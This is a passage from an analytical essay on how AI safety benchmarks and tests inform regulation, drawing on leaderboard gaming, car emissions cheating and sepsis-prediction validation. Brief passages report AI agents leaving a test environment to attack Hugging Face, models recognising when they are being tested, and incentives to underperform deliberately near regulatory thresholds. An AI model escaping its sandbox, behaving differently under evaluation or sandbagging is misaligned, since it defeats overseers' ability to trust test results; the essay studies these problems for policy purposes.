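Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, object to approving AI on the basis of benchmarks at all. They contrast benchmarks with crash tests. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at 60, because engineers know how speed and construction determine the damage. Nobody has a comparable theory of what causes a language model's replies, so a good result on one set of requests does not guarantee how the model will respond to others. They conclude that regulators who rely on benchmarks will certify unsafe systems.

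The researchers tested how much safety scores depend on the format of the requests. They took 160 harmful requests from a safety benchmark, wrote each in 20 slightly different formats and gave them all to 11 models, producing 35,200 replies. For most models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points between formats, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, it varied by up to 20. Chance could account for some of this, since each score came from only 160 replies. But when the researchers compared pairs of formats request by request, the differences were statistically significant in 24% of pairs for the median model, compared with about 5% expected from chance alone.

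The experiment shows that small changes in format can move a safety score. It does not directly show that scores fail to predict behaviour after release, because it only compared versions of a test with each other. All 11 models were also fairly small by current standards. Testers could deal with much of the problem by using many formats and reporting the worst result as well as the average.

The crash-test argument also requires more of a prediction than people usually do. Doctors knew that smoking was linked to lung cancer long before they understood how smoke damages cells, and insurers use a driver's age to estimate risk without explaining any particular crash. Even a weak predictor is informative, as in the earlier hypothetical example, where a pass lowered the chance that a system was unsafe from 20% to 14%.

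Doctors and insurers had records linking the predictor to later outcomes, but AI safety has very few. Such records are evidence of what Wallach and colleagues call predictive validity, which is whether a measurement predicts something outside the test that it should be related to. "How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?" singles out the benchmark MEDFAIR as a notable exception because it links its fairness measures to established measures of clinical performance. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a record for one model may not apply to its successor. The disagreement is therefore less about whether anyone has a causal theory than about whether the link between score and outcome stays stable from one model to the next.

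Some evidence suggests that parts of the link between scores and risk can be measured. Caban describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. A tester could correct for such a regular error, but it was not the same for everyone, and the simulations were less accurate for speakers of African American English.

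A score can also be one factor in an estimate of harm. In a trial of mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers, "How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?" reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good reply in 12.5% of cases involving suicide attempts. The estimated burden of potential harm, which also accounts for how many teenagers use each company's chatbot and how far the replies fell short, was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol. That estimate depends on assumptions about usage and doesn't count actual injuries, but it is closer to what a regulator needs to know than two identical scores.

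Hacking tests have come closest to predicting a real event. AISI's estimates of models' hacking ability had been rising steeply for months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The scores correctly indicated that such models could attack real systems, but not that agents would leave a test environment to do it. The attack also began during an evaluation, so it doesn't show that tests predict behaviour after release. It is a single case, which people remember because it fits the scores. A proper check would include models that scored highly and attacked nothing.

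That case shows a limit to Stanovsky and colleagues' argument. Nobody needs a theory to see that a model can break into a real system once it has done so. A theory matters much more for a claim that a model will not do something dangerous, because that claim must hold under every condition the model will meet. A regulator therefore has better grounds for acting on a bad result than for relaxing after a good one.

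## What happens to a measure once compliance depends on it?

A good result is even less reassuring when a company needs it to sell its product, because the company then has a reason to raise the score and may be able to do so without making its system safer.

### Two laws from the 1970s

Central banks in the early 1970s could not control inflation directly, so they set targets for the money supply. Each country usually chose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that countries had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that July, whose papers the Reserve Bank of Australia published in 1976, he remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for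 control purposes". In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), Goodhart called Britain's own experience "troublesome and at times unhappy".

The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. Goodhart's sentence is narrower. It concerns the relationship between two things, such as a test score and the harm a system does, and that relationship can weaken without disappearing. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the name more broadly, including to cases where people push a metric so far that raising it further does no good or does harm.

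In his later account, *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018), Goodhart calls his remark "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He adds that an authority wants to show that people are meeting its targets, so it may go easy on a firm it suspects of manipulating the result.

Around the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell stated a similar law about social statistics. The more people use an indicator to make decisions, he wrote, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" it monitors. For example, police forces judged by their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved, offered burglars lighter sentences for confessing to more burglaries, probably including some they had not committed. These deals made the clearance rate misleading and the sentences unjust.

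The closest parallel to AI testing in Campbell's work is a school experiment in Texarkana, in the southern United States. Private contractors taught disadvantaged children, and the schools paid them according to the children's gains on a test. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions that would be on the test. Most people thought this scandalous, but Campbell noted that they were still arguing about whether contractors could coach children on similar questions from other tests.

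### Effort moves to the measured task

Neither law explains when a target does more harm than good. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) answers this with a model of a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Its example is a teacher who divides her time between basic skills, which a standard test measures, and curiosity or creative thinking, which it does not. If her pay depends on test results and the two kinds of teaching compete for her time, she will spend more of it on basic skills.

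The best reward for the measured task therefore depends on the other one. When the measurement is perfectly accurate, their formula for two tasks simplifies to

reward = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's benefits from slightly more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of extra effort on the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. Suppose B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1. If the tasks do not affect each other, C₁₂ is 0 and the best reward is 1, the full value of the measured task. If they compete, with C₁₂ at 0.5, the best reward falls to 0.5. If they help each other, with C₁₂ at −0.5, it rises to 1.5.

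Even a perfect test can thus justify only a weak reward for good results, because of other work it does not measure. In the model's home renovation example, the unmeasured part of the work is essential, so the best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for measured parts such as finishing on time. But that result depends on the builder doing some careful work for a flat fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, which is reasonable for teachers but less safe for a company whose safety work delays a release.

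The same reasoning applies to a firm that must pass a safety test. Suppose it has 10 units of effort, puts a of them into hazards that the test covers and b into hazards that it does not, and achieves

protection = 2√a + 2√b

In this example, a firm has 10 units of resources to divide between what the score measures (a) and everything else (b), and protection equals 2√a + 2√b. The square roots mean that each extra unit on either side adds less protection than the one before. With 5 units on each side, protection is 2√5 + 2√5 ≈ 8.9. If a regulator then sets a pass mark that requires a = 9, the firm has 1 unit left for everything else, and protection falls to 2√9 + 2√1 = 8.0. If the score is proportional to a, it rises by 80% while protection falls by about 11%.

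The fall depends on several assumptions, and the table changes them one at a time.

| Situation | Protection before the rule | Protection after it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units, split evenly; pass mark at 9 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| The same firm; pass mark at 6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| A firm that spent 1 unit on each side and adds 8 to pass | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Untested hazards matter half as much | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Each tested unit also does half a unit's work on untested hazards | 9.9 | 10.7 |

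The pass mark does harm when it is high, the budget is fixed, the firm was already dividing that budget sensibly, the untested hazards matter nearly as much as the tested ones, and work on one does little for the other. A mark of 6 does this firm almost no harm. A careless firm doubles its protection, because the rule makes it spend more instead of shifting effort between hazards. So the same pass mark can help at one company and hurt at another. To predict which, regulators would need to know how much a company was already doing, and companies do not usually publish their spending on particular hazards.

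### Leaderboards, funding and leaked questions

The clearest cases of distorted AI tests come from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public ranking with no legal force. Anyone can type a request and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It became the standard ranking for chatbots, partly because users keep asking new questions that developers cannot memorise in advance.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests between 243 models and found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions of their models privately and withdraw the scores they did not like. In one month before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the site. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models also compete there.

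Choosing the best of many results raises a score even if the versions are equally good. If 27 identical models each receive a score with a random error that has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above the true value. Manheim and Garrabrant count this among the variants of Goodhart's law, because picking the highest score also means picking the luckiest error. Meta's versions presumably differed, so some of the gain from choosing among them would have been real.

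Companies could also use data from the contests to improve their models. Google's and OpenAI's models had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with openly available weights shared less than a third. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, and the model's win rate on a test built from similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The experiment does not show which companies trained this way, and part of the improvement may have come from answers that real users would also prefer.

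When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place on the leaderboard for a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". The organisers said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of its contests, in which it gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The downloadable version came 32nd. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, despite its headline, that the site did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one experimental.

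Funding from an AI developer can also compromise a test before any model takes it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when earlier models had managed less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and Epoch kept a separate set that OpenAI could not see. Epoch later measured the released o3 at about 10%, but that was a different version of the model, tested on a different selection of problems and probably with less computing power. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the questions, but the secrecy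 left outsiders unable to tell how much of the 25% to believe.

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, can happen without bad intent because developers train on vast amounts of web text, which includes published test questions. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, measured the effect by writing about a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics. Some families of models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models showed little difference.

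Disappointing performance in real use is weaker evidence of gaming, because a system can also fall short when the work is harder than the test. Chowdhury and Kumar, who run organisations that offer other kinds of evaluation, give the example of Devin in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*. Devin, a coding agent, had impressive benchmark results but failed unexpectedly in hands-on trials.

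### A simulated market and a model of worn-out tests

The usual way to stop models memorising test questions is to keep the questions secret. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated what secrecy might do across a market. The simulation has six developers, a testing organisation, a regulator, the media, four types of investor and 51 groups of customers. Each developer has an ability level in each of six areas, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. Over 40 monthly rounds, developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, guess from their scores what the benchmarks reward, and adjust. By the end they face 13 benchmarks.

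Dave and colleagues compared a simulated market where every benchmark was public with one where every benchmark was private. Their main measure was the gap between a benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it matches best. They ran each version 10 times with a language model making the decisions for developers, investors and the regulator, and 50 times with simple fixed rules. With the language model, keeping benchmarks private shrank the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks but widened it on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap widened on those three in all 10 runs.

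This happens because the private questions in this simulation test a slightly different mix of abilities. Suppose a developer scores 0.5 for knowledge and 0.8 for reasoning. If the public clinical test weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35, the developer gets 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.8 ≈ 0.61. If the private questions weight the two equally, it gets 0.65. The score is higher, but doctors are no better served. When Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and only made the tests private, the consistent pattern disappeared.

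This finding is more about careful test design than about gaming. In the runs with fixed rules, the change in weights accounted for over 90% of the effect, and developers' changes of direction for very little. The researchers invented the weights and have not checked whether any real private benchmark behaves this way. A different set of starting benchmarks also removed two of the three exceptions in the fixed-rule runs. They call the simulation a source of hypotheses. It does not cover a market where a product needs official approval, so it cannot show what a legal pass mark would do.

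Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, use algebra instead. In their model a published score s is a signal of a system's true quality q:

s = q + ξ + ε / B

Here ξ is a systematic bias, for example from leaked questions, ε is random error and B is the benchmark's validity. The random part of the variance is σ² / B², where σ² is the variance of ε, so halving B quadruples it. A question adds most to B when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, and it adds less as developers learn to predict it. As models improve, the easy questions stop distinguishing between them, and only a shrinking number of hard ones still do. The same score is then weaker evidence of quality than it was a year earlier.

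In Esposito and Zhang's model, firms can also spend money to influence which questions go into a benchmark. The more a score affects market access, regulation or reputation, the more a firm gains by steering the test towards its strengths. A firm could do this without cheating on the test itself, for instance by helping to draft the standard for its own models, as companies do in China. In the model, publishing the live questions makes a benchmark lose validity faster, while publishing the procedures behind it helps to keep it valid.

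These results follow almost directly from the assumptions, so the model clarifies the argument without testing it. The data come from micro1, a platform that hires professionals for AI work, and cover more than 1,000 people. The hardest quarter of tasks paid a premium about 28 percentage points higher than the easiest quarter, which supports the claim that good hard questions are expensive but is not evidence that firms game tests. The formula's distinction between the two errors is still useful to a regulator, because running more tests reduces random error but not bias from leaked questions.

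### Car emissions, measured for 15 years

Car emissions are a better-measured case, because researchers could compare the official test with fuel use and exhaust on real roads. European car makers had to measure their cars' carbon dioxide emissions in a laboratory, and the results came to affect taxes and the EU's targets for each manufacturer. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, compared the official figures with drivers' fuel records. It found that new cars' real emissions were about 9% above the official figure in 2001 and about 42% above it in 2015.

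The average official figure for new cars fell from about 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 120 in 2015, a drop of roughly 30%. Adding back the gap between official and real-world emissions gives about 185 grams in 2001 and 170 in 2015, a drop of about 8%. The drivers who log their fuel are not typical, but their habits would have had to change enormously to explain the growth of the gap. Much of that growth came from practices the rules allowed, such as starting the test with a fully charged battery or declaring a figure up to 4% below the one measured. Emissions did fall, so the official figure kept some value, but most of the apparent progress was an effect of the test.

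The Volkswagen scandal concerned different gases, nitrogen oxides from diesel engines, and was plain cheating. The company's engineers wrote software that recognised the laboratory test and fully ran the emission controls only during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. The software went into about 11 million cars before American regulators exposed it in September 2015. The regulators had started asking questions after researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from three diesel cars while driving them on public roads. The two Volkswagens among them emitted between 5 and 35 times the limit.

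In 2016 British officials tested diesels from various manufacturers and found that those built to the newest standard emitted an average of about 500 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in realistic driving, against a laboratory limit of 80. They found no other company using Volkswagen's software. Many manufacturers had relied on an exception that let them turn down emissions controls to protect the engine, and did so at temperatures outside the range of the official test. In 2020 and 2022 the EU's highest court interpreted that exception so narrowly that much of the practice looked illegal.

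From September 2017, new car models in the EU also had to pass a test on public roads. The on-road limit was at first 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams, so a car that only just passed would emit about two-thirds less than the average in the British tests. Roadside measurements have since shown much lower emissions from diesels approved under the new rule than from slightly older ones. The scandal, with its fines and falling diesel sales, may explain some of the difference, but it is hard to see how a car maker could have met the on-road limit without fitting better emission controls.

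The road test set no limit for carbon dioxide, for which the EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test at about the same time. The new test narrowed the gap between official and real-world emissions, but the gap then began to grow again. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated it at about 8% for German cars in 2018 and 14% in 2022.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to recognise a test. A language model may learn to do so without anyone intending it, because evaluations tend to look artificial. Models increasingly show signs of recognising tests, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reports more such signs than for its predecessor. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it, and people also act more carefully when they know an examiner is watching. But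 this recognition weakens the assumption that a model behaves the same in testing as in public use. Evaluators also cannot test a model undetected as easily as the West Virginia researchers tested cars on the road.

### Cheating, optimisation and the effect of AI rules

These cases differ in how far anyone broke a rule.

| Conduct | Example | Was it forbidden? |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving the tester | Volkswagen's software | Yes |
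| Teaching the answers | The Texarkana contractors | Widely condemned, though they argued that raising the score was the agreed goal |
| Submitting a version tuned for the test | Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena | Not specifically, though the organisers objected |
| Reporting the best of many attempts | Private versions on Chatbot Arena | No, the organisers permitted it |
| Using every allowance in the procedure | Carbon dioxide tests before 2017 | Largely not |
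| Moving effort to tested hazards | The firm with 10 units | No |

Fines and whistleblowers can deter the conduct at the top of the table, but they do little about the conduct at the bottom, where a company follows the rules and its score still becomes a less accurate measure of the risk. In the car industry, lawful practices probably distorted the carbon dioxide figures more than fraud did.

There is little direct evidence that AI regulation has caused either kind of behaviour. The documented AI cases come from competition for customers, investors and prestige. They show that developers respond to scores when a lot depends on them, but not how much a legal duty would add to that. California and the EU have been able to enforce their rules for the most capable models only since 2026. China has had percentage pass marks for longer, but the scores are secret, and a provider that writes its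 own question bank could tune its model to those questions without anyone outside knowing.

The most suggestive evidence comes from New York City, where nearly all of the few bias audits that employers posted were favourable. Researchers would need the unpublished audits to tell whether employers with poor results withheld them.

Evidence from leaderboards may be a poor guide to how companies respond to some rules. A company that wants customers tries to make its model look more capable, but a company near a legal threshold, or near a tier in its own safety framework, has an incentive to make its model look less capable. The proposed EU index includes safeguards against deliberate underperformance for this reason. No public case appears to show a developer lowering a score to avoid a legal duty. However, a low score attracts less suspicion than a high one, and a developer that had lowered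 its score would have no reason to publish the better result.

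## What is lost, and gained, when tests replace direct assessment?

The West Virginia researchers whose work led to Volkswagen's exposure could measure exhaust on the road, so they did not need a better laboratory test. Hospitals can check medical software in a similar way because they record what happens to each patient. One such check, on a tool that predicts sepsis, shows that a good score can leave out a lot.

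### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals, released a tool for predicting it. The tool scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

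*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model had an AUC of 0.63 over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model gave an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It caught only 183 patients whom doctors had failed to treat promptly, so there were about 38 stays with an alert for each patient it might have helped.

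University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The tool therefore learned partly to predict what doctors had already noticed. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Epic's figures were not false, but the Michigan test comes closer to measuring what a hospital wants to know when it buys a warning system.

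Epic released a second version in 2022 that used a new definition of sepsis and could be tuned to each hospital. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with between 0.65 and 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. But when the new version was set to catch 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

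### Authorised devices and untested outcomes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises many other medical AI products, mostly through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of 1,357 devices to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the FDA's published summaries of 691 devices and found such outcomes for three.

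Both searches relied on public records and may have missed some trials. Most of the devices are for radiology, and a program that only sharpens an image may not need a trial that measures deaths. But a tool that is said to save lives by warning doctors needs such a trial, or something close to it.

Recalls give some indication of whether early testing matters. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 60 of 950 devices had recalls, and that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

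A later analysis of 903 devices, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), suggests a weaker link between missing clinical studies and recalls. It found recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other differences, a typical device's estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around both figures was far larger than the gap. Recalls also miss the failure seen in Michigan, because a device that works as designed but helps few patients may never be recalled.

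American rules are moving away from requiring this kind of evidence. In October 2026 the health department's technology office finalized its plan to drop the 31 attributes that suppliers of predictive tools had to disclose. Under the same rule, suppliers no longer have to submit plans for real-world testing, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026).

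### What a score leaves out

Some effects of a system appear only when people use it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports several measures of accuracy for the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which ran at three hospitals near Boston without showing its alerts to staff.

| Method | AUC | False alerts per true alert |
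|---|---|---|
| Take the highest score in each stay (for sepsis cases, in the eight hours before onset) | 0.86 | 6 |
| Check every hour whether sepsis follows within eight hours | 0.62 | 24 |
| The same, but mute alerts for eight hours after each one | 0.53 | Not given |

Hospitals mute alerts because staff cannot respond to all of them, so an early false alarm can silence a later alert that matters. Alerts also help only if staff act on them. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing research, describes a randomised trial in which about 39% of patients received early sepsis treatment whether or not doctors could see the software's warning. Another hospital linked a different alert to a short meeting between nurse and doctor, and fewer patients near the alert threshold went on to need more intensive care. Accuracy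 scores could not have shown this difference between the two programmes.

Averages can also hide harm to one group. The next table uses the Boston data, with the last two columns calculated from the published rates.

| Age | Stays | Sepsis cases | AUC | Cases missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 0.87 | 35 | about 60 |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 445 | 0.86 | 183 | about 1,430 |
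| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 | 0.75 | 181 | about 2,340 |

The oldest patients accounted for a quarter of the stays but about 60% of the false alerts. This doesn't show in the overall AUC of 0.86, probably because that figure includes many easy comparisons, such as a frail 80-year-old with a healthy 25-year-old. The tool had its best AUC in the youngest group, yet it missed 35 of that group's 54 cases, because a single alert threshold suits some ages better than others. Few buyers could discover such differences from public documents, since Lin and colleagues found no bias assessment for 91% of devices.

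Other harms go untested because designers write tests for the uses they expect. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act treated general chatbots as a typical limited-risk product, and that people then began using them as therapists. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that long conversations can wear down a chatbot's safety training, which a test of single questions would miss. As of September 2026, according to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the American market used generative AI in a regulated way, so the therapy chatbots had reached the public without any medical test.

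Replacing direct assessment with tests also makes findings harder to contest. A patient harmed because an alarm didn't sound wants to know what happened in her case, but an AUC describes thousands of other patients. She would need the log of her scores and the records of what staff did. An investigation of the hospital would collect these, unlike a product test. She may also be unable to see the evidence behind the score. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports the Michigan researchers' complaint that vendors' performance documents are often confidential and have had no peer review. The researchers could challenge Epic's figures because they had a hospital's records.

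The regulator may also lose expertise. Nearly half of the 903 devices in the recall study qualified for review by an outside body instead of the FDA's own staff. An official who mostly reads other people's certificates gets less practice in judging products and may be slower to notice when a test has stopped working. Nobody appears to have measured this loss, and the recall data do not clearly show that devices eligible for outside review fared worse. But testing can build expertise if the government does the work itself. AISI's staff presumably learned a great deal about network defence in the five months they spent building Zero Energy.

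Finally, a passed test can make it unclear who is responsible. The vendor can point to its score, the hospital to the vendor's documents and the doctor to the hospital's alarm. In Michigan, Epic could defend its figure under its own definition, although the tool served patients badly. Health insurers reinforce this reliance on tests by paying for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that they improve outcomes, as Abulibdeh and colleagues note. Car makers have a stricter duty and must allow for "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle even if the contract forbids it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

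Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports on an August 2026 FDA discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices. Under the paper, filing a document about an underlying model would not authorise the model's use in any device, and the sponsor would still have to show that its device is safe and effective.

### What tests make possible

The Michigan researchers could do their study only because the hospital was already using the tool on patients, and by the time they published, hundreds of other hospitals had it too. One of Lee's co-authors said that if nobody has tested AI on people, "then people become the test". A test before sale can stop a bad product earlier.

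A regulator that requires years of outcome data before allowing a clinical tool can also harm patients, by keeping a useful tool from them. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. An early warning, combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the early-warning group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5 for the other patients.

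A common test also makes it possible to compare firms. The 2026 study of Epic's second version found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 at different health systems. If one hospital reported 0.84 for product X and another reported 0.90 for product Y, the difference could easily come from the patients. Running both products on the same records removes that explanation. The study compared Epic's old and new versions this way and found the new one better at every site.

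Tests are usually cheaper than direct assessment, and for some outcomes they are much cheaper. If 10% of patients with sepsis die in hospital and an alarm reduces this to 9%, a trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the change would need about 13,500 patients with sepsis in each of two groups. At the 3.3% rate of sepsis in the 2026 study, the trial would have to follow more than 800,000 hospital visits.

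Researchers can sometimes get numbers of that size from existing records. *Digital innovation in healthcare* used data on 718,000 patients of the British National Health Service and found that deaths fell significantly in two of three hospital groups after they introduced sepsis screening, even after adjustment for existing trends. This is weaker evidence than a trial would give, because other changes may have happened at the same time. A hospital can also run software silently, as the Boston researchers did for 11 weeks, to measure its accuracy on local patients without exposing them to its mistakes. Cost is therefore a strong argument against large trials but a fairly weak one against local checks.

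Tests give companies predictability as well. Under the 510(k) route, a firm knows roughly what it has to prove, and investors can judge its progress. BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* reports that more than 1,500 AI devices had FDA authorisation by April 2026. But if the evidence for an early device was thin, each later device that claims equivalence to it inherits the gap.

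A published test limits officials too. An official who can investigate as she chooses can keep questioning a company she distrusts and approve one she likes with little scrutiny. With a fixed test, she has to treat them alike, or at least explain why she did not.

### How much may a regulator demand?

The principle of proportionality in EU law also limits officials. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, work out what it means for tests of the most capable AI models. Several of them work at the Commission's AI Office, which would apply the principle, although they write in a personal capacity.

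The principle requires an evaluation to be suitable, necessary and balanced. A suitable evaluation gives enough information about the risk in question. Mougan and colleagues look for realistic conditions, sensitivity to real changes in ability, a clear link to the risk and sound measurement. Necessity means that a regulator may not demand an evaluation if another gives at least as much information with less burden. Balance means that the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit.

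In the invented example below, a regulator wants to know whether a model can exploit software flaws. The model already passes every quiz, and an evaluation needs an information value of at least 3 to be suitable.

| Evaluation | Burden | Information | May the regulator require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 1 | 1 | No, it is unsuitable because it reveals too little |
| Guided hacking task | 2 | 4 | Yes |
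| Older hacking task | 5 | 4 | No, it is unnecessary because the guided task is as informative and cheaper |
| Full simulated attack | 10 | 8 | Only if the extra information justifies the extra burden |

The last row requires judgement, and Mougan and colleagues suggest proceeding in stages. A regulator could start with a cheap test and require a more demanding one if the model passes or the result is unclear. In their example, the cheapest of three hacking evaluations shows the model which code contains the flaw, so, like a quiz, it is better for ruling out a danger than for confirming one. They also weigh the burden against the company's size and ask how far its constraints are self-inflicted, which might include a release date it chose.

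Nobody can yet quantify how much information an evaluation provides. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation can be more informative about one aspect of a risk and less informative about another, so officials still have to make a value judgement. That may favour companies, which can document the money and staff time an evaluation takes, while the regulator struggles to quantify what it would learn. However, two legal doctrines favour the regulator. EU courts allow regulators some discretion in complex technical assessments, and the precautionary principle gives considerable weight to continuing evaluations until there is adequate confidence in the estimate of risk.

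The article is about evaluations of models, but its reasoning could also justify direct assessment. A field study that only repeated a laboratory result would fail the necessity test. The Boston study would probably pass, because no test of single predictions could have shown what happens when a hospital mutes its alerts.

### Harms that nobody can wait for

Counting outcomes does not work for rare catastrophes, partly because the first one counted might be the one everybody wanted to prevent. A record without disasters also has to be very long to be reassuring. If the annual chance of a disaster is p and the years are independent, the chance of n quiet years is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 26%, ten quiet years would still happen about 5% of the time. Ruling out an annual chance of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 quiet years.

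A regulator who rejected capability evaluations of these harms for lack of outcome data would therefore have almost no evidence to act on. But officials can still examine in advance the conditions in which a harm would occur. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the authorities spent $14.5 billion on flood defences around New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, although weakened public services had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. Similarly, a government that fears AI attacks on hospitals can test the model before any attack happens, and can also check whether hospitals have backups and know how to work without their computers.

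### When each argument holds

The case for direct assessment is strongest when harm is recorded and common enough to count within weeks or months, and when results vary from place to place. It also helps if the assessment puts few people at risk. Sepsis software meets all of these conditions, so hospitals have little excuse for relying on the vendor's score instead.

The case for tests is strongest when the harm would be rare, very large or irreversible, or when products change faster than anyone can collect data on outcomes. The test must also be close enough to the real task that failing it is evidence of a problem in actual use.

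Enough people use chatbots as therapists for researchers to study the effects directly, and a conversation can go wrong in ways that a short test would miss. But the companies hold most of the conversations, so the argument for direct assessment depends on whether they give researchers access.

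## How can rules use tests without letting them define risk?

Where companies refuse that access, or the harm is too rare to count, regulators will keep writing tests into their rules. One way to stop a test from defining risk is to delete it from the rule, as American financial regulators had to do with credit ratings after the 2008 crisis.

### What replaced credit ratings

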